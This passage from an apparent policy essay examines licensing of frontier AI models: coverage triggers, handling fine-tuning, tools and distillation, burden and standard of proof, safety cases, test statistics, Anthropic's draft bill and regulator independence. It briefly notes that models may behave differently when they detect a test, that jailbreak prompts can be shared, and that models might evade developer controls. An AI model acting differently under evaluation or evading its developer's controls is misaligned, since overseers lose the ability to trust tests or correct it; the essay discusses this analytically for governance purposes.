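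*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats publishing a model's weights as a different kind of release from giving customers access to a hosted model. The distinction is worth keeping in any licence, because a model may be acceptable when the developer hosts it and can watch for abuse, but not when it can be downloaded.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with the company. They compare AI development with banking, where products change quickly and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a medicine that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. Many of the risks they worry about also aren't tied to any one model. For example, a foreign state might steal a valuable algorithm, a saboteur might join the staff, or executives might quietly abolish an internal safety check.

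Company-level rules would also avoid some disputes about what counts as a new model. A developer would report regularly on any major new abilities it had found, and separately on any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a severe risk, whatever it called that decision. Ball has since connected the preference for regulating companies with free speech law, in a passage that thezvi reproduces in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. His idea is that some regulation of the laboratories could survive even if courts gave the models strong protection as speech.

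Ball and Ramakrishnan were choosing whom to regulate, and left open whether the rules should be light disclosure duties or something as strict as nuclear licensing. Under a company licence based on their proposal, an authority worried about one model could only suspend the whole company or do nothing, unless the licence also required a decision on each important release. Lawyers would then argue about which releases were important, which is not much easier to settle than which models are new. Still, aviation has managed for decades with separate permissions for airlines and aircraft. A company licence combined with approval of each deployed system would cover more of the table than licensing any single unit.

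### Who has to apply

A trigger is the test for who needs a licence, and it can apply to something other than the licensed unit. California's SB 53, for example, imposes duties on a whole company based on the size of one training run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should be scrutinised and what officials can measure.

Compute is the most common trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of text fragments the model trains on, and then by six. A model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the usual American threshold of 10²⁶. But developers train models further after this first stage, and Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that this later training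 took 10% to 20% of the total in 2025. If it took 15%, the total would be about 1.06 × 10²⁶, and the developer would need a licence only if the law counts the later training.

The FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, to the compute used in the original run. On one reading, a start-up that downloaded a very large model and fine-tuned it for an afternoon would become a "frontier developer", though only with the lightest set of duties. The definition doesn't specify whether to count failed runs or the compute used to produce artificial training text.

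More fundamentally, compute is an increasingly poor guide to danger. OpenAI's small model o1-mini, released alongside o1 in 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models as chips get cheaper. The sponsors of SB 1047 tried to prevent this by adding a second test, a training cost of at least $100 million.

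A threshold could instead move with the technology. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests covering any model with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute. This would keep the list of covered models short, but a model would be released from the rules once somebody else built one with more than ten times its compute, even though the older model was as dangerous as before.

Licensing models that can do dangerous things would be more direct. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that people often discover a model's abilities only after training or even after release. Requiring a licence for models with dangerous abilities may also lead companies to test less, if finding such an ability means months of review.

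Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), nonetheless uses a capability trigger. Officials measure a model's hacking skills with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 and cleared one from OpenAI in July, which the Center for American Progress regards as licensing in practice in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Keeping the benchmark secret may make it harder to cheat, but it also prevents developers from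 planning around the threshold.

Spending is easier to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a trigger of more than $1 billion spent on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or planned for the current one. A company might divide its spending between subsidiaries to stay below the trigger, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating related firms as one, and the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together. But under the bill, a "large" developer must meet a revenue test as well as the spending test, so a laboratory could spend $5 billion of its investors' money before selling anything and still not be "large".

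These triggers work better together. Compute and spending are crude measures, but an authority can use them to decide in advance whom to examine. Capability tests can then help it decide how strict to be with the model.

### One model, changed three times

Suppose an authority has licensed a developer to host a model, M, as a chat service. The safety case covers M with filters on and no tools. The developer then fine-tunes M, gives it tools and uses it to train a smaller model. Other regulators have long dealt with changing products, and their rules give fairly clear answers for some of these changes.

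An American reactor operator can make many changes without asking the regulator first. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, it needs a licence amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight criteria. Four cover increases that are more than minimal in the likelihood or consequences of accidents and equipment failures the operator has already analysed. The other four cover a new type of accident, an equipment failure with a new result, a breach of the design limits on the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and a departure from approved methods of analysis. The operator applies the criteria itself, records its reasons and reports to the regulator at least every 24 months.

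The FDA generally requires a new submission for a moderate-risk medical device if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in its intended use. Since 2022, the law has also let a manufacturer ask the agency to approve a plan of future changes, along with the tests each one must pass. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

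**Fine-tuning.** The developer trains M on more Portuguese text to improve its translations. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to, so the developer can't be sure the risk is unchanged until it has tested the new version. The device rule therefore fits better than the reactor rule, which lets an operator make and record some changes without an amendment. The authority could approve routine fine-tuning in advance, on condition that the developer repeats an agreed set of tests and stops if the results get worse. Fine-tuning on laboratory methods for growing viruses should fall outside that plan and need a new decision.

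**New tools.** The developer lets M browse the web, run programs and send email. The weights haven't changed, so a licence that named only the weights would not require a new decision. Under a version of the reactor rule, the licence would need an amendment because the tools make a different type of accident possible. M could previously draft a fraudulent message for somebody else to send, and now it could send thousands itself. The device rule would also support requiring a new decision, since acting on a customer's behalf is a new intended use.

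In the U.S. House bill, "adding a new feature" can be a "substantial modification", but only if the change is significant and "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is nearly circular, because the developer has to assess the risk to know whether the change requires an assessment. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write clearer criteria. Even then, a substantial modification would lead to a disclosure, not a decision by an official.

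**Distillation.** The developer trains a much smaller model, S, on M's answers. S has new weights, so it should need its own approval as a new product rather than a change to M, just as a small reactor built next to a large one is a second reactor. The FDA often allows a shorter route to market for a new device that is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully sold, and a regulator could offer something similar for S. The developer could reuse the parts of M's safety case that still apply, but it should test refusals again on S, because a small model can learn a larger one's skills without learning to refuse the same requests.

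If the licence requirement depended on compute alone, S might not need a licence, because training it could take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company licence would still cover S if M's developer had made it. If a customer had made S from M's answers, the authority would have to find the customer and show that it needed a licence too.

### Developers who never apply

The most serious practical objection to licensing is that the developers who cause the most trouble may be outside the system. Rivals have often caught up with a leading model quickly. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and about seven months later Google's DeepMind had built Gopher, which did better on a wide range of tests. Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach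 of Meta's terms.

An authority that refused a licence to a leading model might therefore see a developer outside the licensing system publish a comparable one, and nobody could recall the copies. The unlicensed model could come out first if the authority took longer to decide than rivals took to catch up. *From Turing to Tomorrow* raises this problem for Britain, where strict rules could deny people the benefits of AI without doing much to reduce the risk worldwide.

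Even a short delay can be useful, though how useful depends heavily on the threat. Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Those partners then get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. Thirty days is enough time to repair some software, but far too little to develop and distribute a vaccine.

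Authorities also have some control over foreign models. They can require domestic cloud companies that host the weights, and businesses that build products on them, to hold a licence, although this won't stop someone from running the model on suitable hardware at home. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining the regulatory scheme. This could restrain very large training runs if chip-making countries agreed, but it would do much less to restrain fine-tuning and distillation, which need fewer chips.

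Other countries might also copy the rules. Carpenter and Ezell worry that developers will move to places with weak regulation, but they point out that European drug rules were once looser than American ones and later moved towards them. That took decades, however, and a model file can cross a border more easily than a poor medicine can.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies may not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer beyond heavy spending on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. The objection is therefore strong against a licence meant to prevent any model from having a particular skill, but much weaker against one meant to stop the leading companies from losing control of their own most powerful systems, since those companies are few, well known and mostly within reach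 of American law.

### Whether licensing protects the largest companies

The other common objection is that big companies can afford licences and small ones can't. Preparing a safety case, staffing a compliance department and waiting months for a decision cost much the same whether a developer has a hundred customers or a hundred million. Smith, who supports licensing, warned that excessively complex or overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval may work best when an industry has few firms, because a regulator can keep track of them, so the regulator could find it convenient if the industry stayed that way.

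The usual way to protect small companies is to set a high threshold. In a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin defended the FRONTIER Act by saying that it ties coverage to very large AI investments and leaves start-ups alone. A high threshold does protect a company with twenty employees, but it does less for a challenger that has just raised its first billion dollars and must take on the same duties as rivals with far more revenue. A government could reduce that burden by subsidising the tests or charging fees in proportion to revenue. It could also publish firm deadlines so that a new company doesn't run out of money while waiting for a decision.

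A high threshold also makes the system easier to escape, because the start-ups it exempts may one day be able to build dangerous models cheaply. Lowering the threshold would cover those start-ups, but it would also give the largest companies more of the protection that critics complain about. The FRONTIER Act favours the smaller companies. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them, so lowering one would take another Act of Congress.

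## Burden of proof: what the applicant must show

Often the evidence won't settle whether a model is safe enough to license. The developer's tests may show good results but cover only part of what the model can do, and two competent experts may interpret those results differently. The decision then depends on who carries the burden of proof.

### Producing evidence and persuading with it

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. One is to give the decision-maker some evidence. The other is to persuade the decision-maker, and the party with this duty loses if the evidence leaves the question open. The standard of proof is a separate rule about how convincing the evidence must be. In most American civil cases, the claimant has to show that its version is more likely true than not. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and judges who put a number on that often say 90%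 or more.

American drug law requires the company both to produce the evidence and to prove that its drug works. The FDA's *new drug and antibiotic regulations part 4* requires a firm that wants a hearing about its drug to submit the studies it relies on, including the protocols and raw data. In *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger*, a 1973 Supreme Court case, the firm sold products containing citrus bioflavonoid, a plant compound. It submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies to support them, and the FDA withdrew its approvals without having to show that the products were useless.

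A law can also split the duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to produce regular reports, but the Secretary of Commerce would have to persuade the decision-maker at a hearing that a model was dangerous enough to stop. The usual argument for giving the applicant both duties is that it profits from the activity and can get the evidence most easily. To investigate a frontier model properly, an outsider would need the weights, a lot of chips and help from the people who trained it.

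### Medicines, reactors and chemicals

| Law | Legal test | Who loses if the evidence is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| US medicines | Tests that show safety, and "substantial evidence" that the drug works | The company |
| US reactors | "Reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger the public | The operator |
| EU chemicals (REACH), registration | A complete file of data, which grows with the quantity sold | The company, but the file doesn't have to prove safety |
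| US chemicals, new, before 2016 | Grounds for concern, which the government had to find within a deadline | The public, because production could begin |
| US chemicals, new, since 2016 | A government finding on every chemical | The company, which faces limits or a ban until it supplies the data |
| US chemicals already on sale | "Unreasonable risk", which the government has to show | The government |

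For medicines, the law specifies both what the applicant must show and what kind of evidence is required. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, the FDA can refuse a drug if test results show that it is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if there is insufficient information. The statute's definition of "substantial evidence", quoted in Justia's *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), requires adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will work as its label claims. The FDA traditionally took this to mean two trials, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with supporting evidence.

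The 1962 amendments to American drug law directed the FDA to refuse a drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, and to withdraw any earlier approval on the same ground, as a 1973 Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw explains. Courts also use "substantial evidence" for a much weaker test when they review an agency's decisions, so a legislature that borrowed the phrase for AI would have to say which meaning it intended.

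The test for reactors is vaguer. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" without defining it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for "reasonable assurance" that a plant can run without endangering the public. Opponents of a Virginia plant near a geological fault argued that "reasonable assurance" meant proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1976. The commission also has numerical goals, including that a neighbour's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from other accidents. Engineers can estimate the reactor risk because they have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and diesel generators fail, but nobody has comparable records for the parts of an AI model.

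Under the "No data, no market" rule in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it with test data. The required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete, and the company can generally start after three weeks unless it hears otherwise. The company therefore has to produce evidence, but it doesn't have to persuade the agency that the substance is safe. REACH is stricter about listed substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. A company that wants to use one has to show that it can control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable substitute exists.

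American chemicals law shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. It had to submit any test results it already had, but it did not have to run any tests, and production could begin if the EPA took no action. The agency usually could not order tests until it had shown that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to show without the tests. These rules could discourage companies from testing their own chemicals.

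In 2016 Congress required the EPA to make a finding on each new chemical before production starts. If the agency has too little information, it must issue an order that limits or forbids the chemical in the meantime. For chemicals already on sale, the government still has to show unreasonable risk, though the reform made this easier. The old test was very hard to meet. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer. Two years later a court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. The EPA did not ban the last form of asbestos still in use until 2024.

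The 1976 Act had also let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without a review. Legislators writing an AI licensing law would have to decide whether to do the same for models released before it took effect. If those models were exempt, developers would have a reason to release as many as possible before that date.

### When a release is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows how strict the standard of proof should be. Suppose that releasing a safe model brings a gain of 1, releasing a dangerous one brings a loss of 100, and refusing brings neither. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected value of release is

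(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100 = 1 − 101*p*.

This is positive only when *p* is below 1/101, or about 1%. More generally, if a safe release gains *G* and a dangerous one loses *L*, release is worthwhile only when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

A law could let an official stop a model only after proving that it is more likely than not to be dangerous, or it could require the developer to show that the chance of danger is below 1%.

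| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected value of release | If the official must prove danger | If the developer must show a chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.495 | Release | Release |
| 5% | −4.05 | Release | Refusal |
| 40% | −39.4 | Release | Refusal |
| 60% | −59.6 | Refusal | Refusal |

The laws give the same result for a very safe model and for a very dangerous one. If the probability that a model is dangerous is between about 1% and 50%, they give opposite results on the same evidence. On these numbers, the expected harm from releasing any model in that range exceeds the expected benefit.

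Shifting the burden of proof to the developer is not enough if the standard of proof stays the same. A developer that only had to show that its model was more likely safe than dangerous could get a licence despite a 49% chance of disaster. Limiting that chance to 1% would require a stricter standard than most judges' idea of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Who bears the burden matters most when there is hardly any evidence, while the standard matters most when there is a fair amount.

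The result also depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss from a dangerous release equals the gain from a safe one, the threshold is 50%, and the ordinary civil standard is about right. If the loss is 10,000 times the gain, the threshold is about 0.01%. People who argue about the burden of proof for AI are often arguing about how bad the worst outcome could be. Somebody who expects faulty software and some fraud will reasonably ask for much less proof than somebody who expects a pandemic.

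The calculation leaves out several things, most importantly that an authority can ask for another test. Suppose the chance of danger is 5%, so immediate release has an expected value of −4.05. A test catches 90% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one, but its fees and delay reduce the expected value by 0.2. If the developer releases the model only after a pass, there is a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 0.5% chance of losing 100. The expected value is 0.95 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25, so testing is better than immediate release or outright refusal.

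Delay does harm even when the regulator eventually approves a model. If the model would help doctors find treatments sooner, patients lose out during each month of review. The calculation also assumes that refusing a licence prevents the harm, which is less true if a rival is about to publish a similar model. And it assumes that somebody can estimate *p*. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI may involve "Knightian uncertainty", meaning that there is no sound basis for assigning a probability. The formula can't be used in that case, so the outcome depends on which party bears the burden of proof.

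### How a veto changes the testing

A developer that bears only part of the harm will accept a higher risk than society would. If the developer bears only 5 of the loss of 100 and strangers bear the rest, release is profitable for it whenever *p* is below 1/6, or about 17%. It would therefore accept a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and would have little reason to pay for more tests. If a regulator approves only models with a chance below 1%, the developer has to keep testing until the evidence shows the model meets that limit, or give up on releasing it.

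In a 2007 formal model by Daniel Carpenter and the political scientist Michael Ting, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, but the regulator sees every experiment and can veto the launch. In a related 2019 model by the economists Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani, research costs money and the firm can stop at any time. Carpenter and Ezell conclude from this work that a regulator with a higher standard than the firm's own leads the firm to test more and follow the regulator's preferred methods more closely. They add that most of the cost of approval comes from those experiments rather than from the official decision.

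The effect has a limit, because a firm pays for research in the hope of launching a product. If the standard is so high that the firm expects to fail, it will abandon the product early, and the public loses both the product and the knowledge the tests would have produced. A very strict standard can therefore lead to less testing than a moderate one.

A drug company also has a reason to behave well because it will have to apply again. Carpenter and Ezell note that a company's newest drugs are usually its most profitable, partly because of patents, so a bad reputation with the regulator can delay the drugs it most wants to sell. This incentive would probably be stronger in AI, where a leading developer may have a new model ready within months.

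The economic models assume that the regulator sees all the tests, but an AI developer can easily test in private. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test. A developer that tests ten slightly different versions and submits only the best result has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one pass. An AI authority would therefore need advance notice of the tests, as the FDA has for drug trials, and all the results.

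### What a safety case contains

An applicant can meet the duty to persuade by submitting a safety case. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil and gas installation in the North Sea after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain in writing why its own installation is safe enough, not just show that it has followed a list of rules.

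In the earlier example, a developer wants to host model M as a chat service with filters on and no tools. In its safety case, the developer would first state the exact claim, for example that M will not give significant help to anybody trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The developer would then specify the version, customers, filters and period the claim covers. Several kinds of argument could support the claim.

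**M lacks the ability.** The developer could remove M's refusals, give M to one group of biology students and only a search engine to another, and compare how the groups perform on harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. If the first group does no better, M probably adds little. This is a strong argument when it works, because no prompt can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have. The argument gets harder to make as models improve.

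**The safeguards hold.** M could help but refuses, and a separate filter catches requests that M fails to refuse. The evidence comes mainly from experts who spend hundreds of hours attacking the system. The case is weaker if the filter wrongly blocks many ordinary biology students, because the developer would face commercial pressure to loosen it.

**The developer would notice and react.** Even if somebody gets a few dangerous answers, the developer could detect the pattern and close the account before the person has enough information to act on. To support this claim, the developer could have testers pose as customers and record how long its staff take to detect them.

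The applicant must show that nobody can steal the model's weights. A thief who had them could run the model without its filters and train it to stop refusing requests, so the applicant's arguments about safeguards and monitoring both depend on keeping the weights secure.

How the arguments fit together matters as much as how strong each one is. If a case needs four independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Separate barriers make a case stronger, because an attack has to get past all of them. If the refusals fail against 10% of attacks and the filter misses 10%, only 1% would get through both, provided that the failures are independent. But the failures may well be correlated. If the developer trained the filter on labels produced by M, a disguised request that gets past M's refusals will often get past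 the filter too.

A safety case should also report the results that count against it. The applicant writes the document, and it is easy to write one for a system that everybody already believes is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

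The staged scheme in *Certified Safe* is closer to an examination, with a list of requirements and experiments to test them. Its five main challenges include writing a list that is specific and complete, and designing experiments that reliably test each item. Officials can check a list more easily than a safety case, and China already uses numerical pass marks for some AI services, but a list can miss dangers that its writers didn't think of. A safety case can cover these, though the authority then needs people who can recognise a bad argument. A sensible law would probably require both a list and a safety case.

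### What 10,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a model that rarely fails can pass every test by luck. If the rate is *r*, the chance of no failures in 10,000 tests is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. As a rule of thumb, the bound after *n* tests without failure is 3/*n*.

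If people use the model 100 million times a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures a day. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

That calculation treats the tests as a random sample of everyday use. If every test was a request for help with a dangerous pathogen, the bound applies only to such requests. Suppose one use in 100,000 is such a request. The model would then get 1,000 of them a day, and on average at most 0.3 would succeed, or about one every three days. An authority therefore needs to know what kinds of request the developer sampled before it can judge whether a clean result is reassuring.

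The evidence is even weaker for adversarial use, because adversaries don't choose their requests at random. Somebody who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, has about a 26% chance of getting through at least once. A skilled attacker will do better by learning from each refusal. If the attacker posts a successful prompt online, it could work nearly 100% of the time for anyone who copies it, until the developer fixes the model.

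The tests may also be less independent than they look. A developer might produce 10,000 prompts by using another model to reword 50 basic ideas. If the tested model's answers depend almost entirely on the idea rather than the wording, the developer has in effect run about 50 tests, and the upper bound is about 6%. The tests will not represent every way customers use the model, either. They may be short and in English, while a customer carries on a conversation for three days in Yoruba. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

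Drug trials have a similar statistical limit. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its rate is still one in 1,000. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators usually know where to look for harm, for example in the liver, which many drugs strain. A rare side effect also harms only patients who take the drug, so doctors can report the first cases and regulators can react. By contrast, one successful attempt to build a pandemic virus with a model's help could harm people who had never used the model.

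Clean tests can still rule out a model that fails often, and they are much more useful when a developer combines them with an argument about why failures should be rare. But they can't establish by themselves that a model used 100 million times a day will never do something terrible.

### Does the burden amount to a ban?

A law that requires developers to prove an advanced model is safe looks like a ban if nobody can prove it. Aircraft engineers know in detail why a wing stays on, but AI researchers cannot yet explain most of what a large model does. Critics also warn that officials who accept anything less than proof may demand thousands of pages that only a large company can afford to write, or a narrow test that has little to do with catastrophe, such as whether the model ever uses a racial slur.

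Licensing laws don't require applicants to prove safety with certainty. A law that did would ban every new model, and every medicine as well. The FDA approves drugs that it knows will kill a few patients, and the "reasonable assurance" standard for nuclear reactors leaves some risk of an accident. An AI law could set a standard that depends on how much harm a model could plausibly do. For example, if the worst loss is twice the gain, the developer would only have to show that the chance of danger is below a third, which developers of most ordinary AI products could do easily.

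A more limited permission can also require less evidence. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of being dangerous, so it fails the 1% test for general release. If the developer gave it only to 500 vetted researchers, the gain might be 0.1 and the largest loss 2. The threshold would be 0.1/2.1, or nearly 5%, and the model would qualify. The limited release would also give the developer evidence for a later application, as early drug trials do. This works only if the loss stays small, so it is a poor argument for publishing weights.

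A developer could also compare its model with those already available. Even if it cannot show that the new model is safe in absolute terms, it might be able to show that the model gives attackers no more help than one that anyone can download. Refusing a licence would then prevent little harm. But if each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, although no single increase looked serious. An authority can prevent this gradual drift by comparing every model with the same fixed reference. It also has to count total use, since a second equally risky model may increase the number of people who try to misuse one.

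These replies answer most of the objection, but not all of it. A licensing system with a reasonable legal standard can still come close to a ban in practice. The United States approved no new power reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand for electricity had a lot to do with that. Some future models may have the dangerous ability, safeguards that break under attack, and no comparable existing model. Every argument available to the applicant would then fail, and an honest authority would have to refuse the licence. Supporters of licensing should admit that refusal would ban that model, possibly for a long time. Whether the ban was justified would depend on the size of the loss and on whether refusal actually kept the danger away.

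### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a federal bill that would keep the burden of persuasion on the government. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biology, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The framework Anthropic released at the time, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that developers publish test results and regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator. The draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, puts parts of that framework into legal language.

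Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that only a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request.

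The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures for deaths and damage, but it lets the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order and defend it at a hearing afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to convince a judge before it could block a model. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would need its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

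The draft puts the government close to the position of the official in the earlier calculation who must prove danger, except that the department would have to prove a risk of disaster, not that a disaster was more likely than not. A judge might decide that a 10% chance was enough. But neither "foreseeable" nor "imminent" specifies a probability, and "imminent" might not cover a model that gives terrorists help they would need a year to use. If the evidence was missing or evenly balanced, the model would stay available.

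*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, to the criticism that this burden was too high. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". He added that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers. Export controls had recently halted access to two of Anthropic's own models, for more than two weeks in June.

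Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, took the possibility of abuse seriously but rejected the comparison, because workplace and chemical accidents are ordinary dangers that a court can weigh against the benefits, while some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz also noted that the workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and argued that the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. That argument is strongest when a few days' delay would allow irreversible harm, as when the developer is about to publish the weights. It is weaker for a hosted model that hospitals already depend on, because a mistaken order could itself hurt people.

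Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised to rewrite the draft bill's wording on state laws, which the company admitted was "not precise enough". Cimino said that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for deaths and damage, which came from California law, and that Anthropic would keep discussing the power to block models. Lower thresholds would let the government act on smaller disasters, but the Commerce Department would still have to prove its case before a judge could stop a model.

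## Refusal by an independent body

Putting the burden of proof on a developer has little effect unless somebody can refuse a developer who fails to meet it. Anthropic's draft bill would leave refusal to a judge, who could act only after the Commerce Department asked. Most licensing laws let a specialist regulator refuse an application on its own authority and defend the refusal afterwards.

### What it takes to refuse

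The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rarely refuses a reactor outright, because companies with weak applications tend to withdraw them or let them stall. It did refuse one in January 2022. The start-up Oklo had applied in March 2020 to build and run Aurora, a 1.5-megawatt reactor of an unusual design, in Idaho. The commission's staff repeatedly asked for more information about the worst accident the reactor could plausibly have and about which of its parts mattered for safety. They denied the application because they still saw large gaps in Oklo's answers. They had not found that Aurora was dangerous, and Oklo was free to apply again. It later began work on a new application for a larger version.

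The NRC had legal authority to refuse, since federal law forbids anyone to run a reactor without a licence, and Oklo couldn't start while it waited for a decision. The NRC's regulations list what an application must contain, which gave it stated grounds for refusal. It had engineers who could tell a thin accident analysis from a good one, and no deadline after which an unfinished review counted as an approval. Its rules required the staff to put their reasons in writing, so Oklo knew what to fix. Oklo could also have appealed by demanding a hearing.

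Removing any of these weakens the power to refuse. If the grounds are too vague, an official can refuse a model because it jokes about the president. If they are too narrow, the official may have to approve a model that is dangerous in a way the legislature didn't foresee. An official who doesn't have to give reasons can hide a bad decision, and the applicant can't learn from it.

The kind of appeal also affects who holds the power to refuse. American courts reviewing a regulator's scientific judgement usually ask whether it was reasonable and had support in the record, and they send a bad decision back to the agency. If a court decides everything afresh, as it would under Anthropic's draft, the judge in effect takes over that power from the engineers. This gives a company better protection against a biased official, but it leaves a generalist judge to choose between two teams of experts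 who disagree about a model that is a few weeks old.

### Independent of whom?

A regulator needs to be independent of both the companies it regulates and the politicians who oversee it, and it can easily be independent of one but not the other.

In December 2011 the FDA concluded that Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, was safe to sell without a prescription to girls of any age. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled the agency and made it refuse to allow such sales. The manufacturer wanted them allowed, so nobody could accuse the FDA of refusing in order to help the company. In 2013 a federal judge found that Sebelius had acted for political reasons and ordered the agency to lift the restriction.

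European certification of medical devices has the opposite weakness. The private bodies that certify devices don't take orders from ministers about individual products, but manufacturers choose and pay them. One such body, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French firm PIP for years while PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, which it hid before TÜV's inspections. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

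Fees alone don't make a regulator dependent on the companies that pay them. Who picks the examiner seems to matter more. Drug companies pay for more than half of the FDA's work on medicines, but Congress sets the fees, and a company that dislikes its reviewer can't go to another agency for US approval.

The United States usually shields regulators from politicians by setting up a commission whose members serve fixed terms and whom the president can dismiss only for a serious reason. This protection has weakened. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar limit on dismissing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without stating a cause, a month after ordering the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

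Most of the American AI bills give the decision to the Commerce Department rather than to a politically independent body. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, and the department's main job is to promote American business.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

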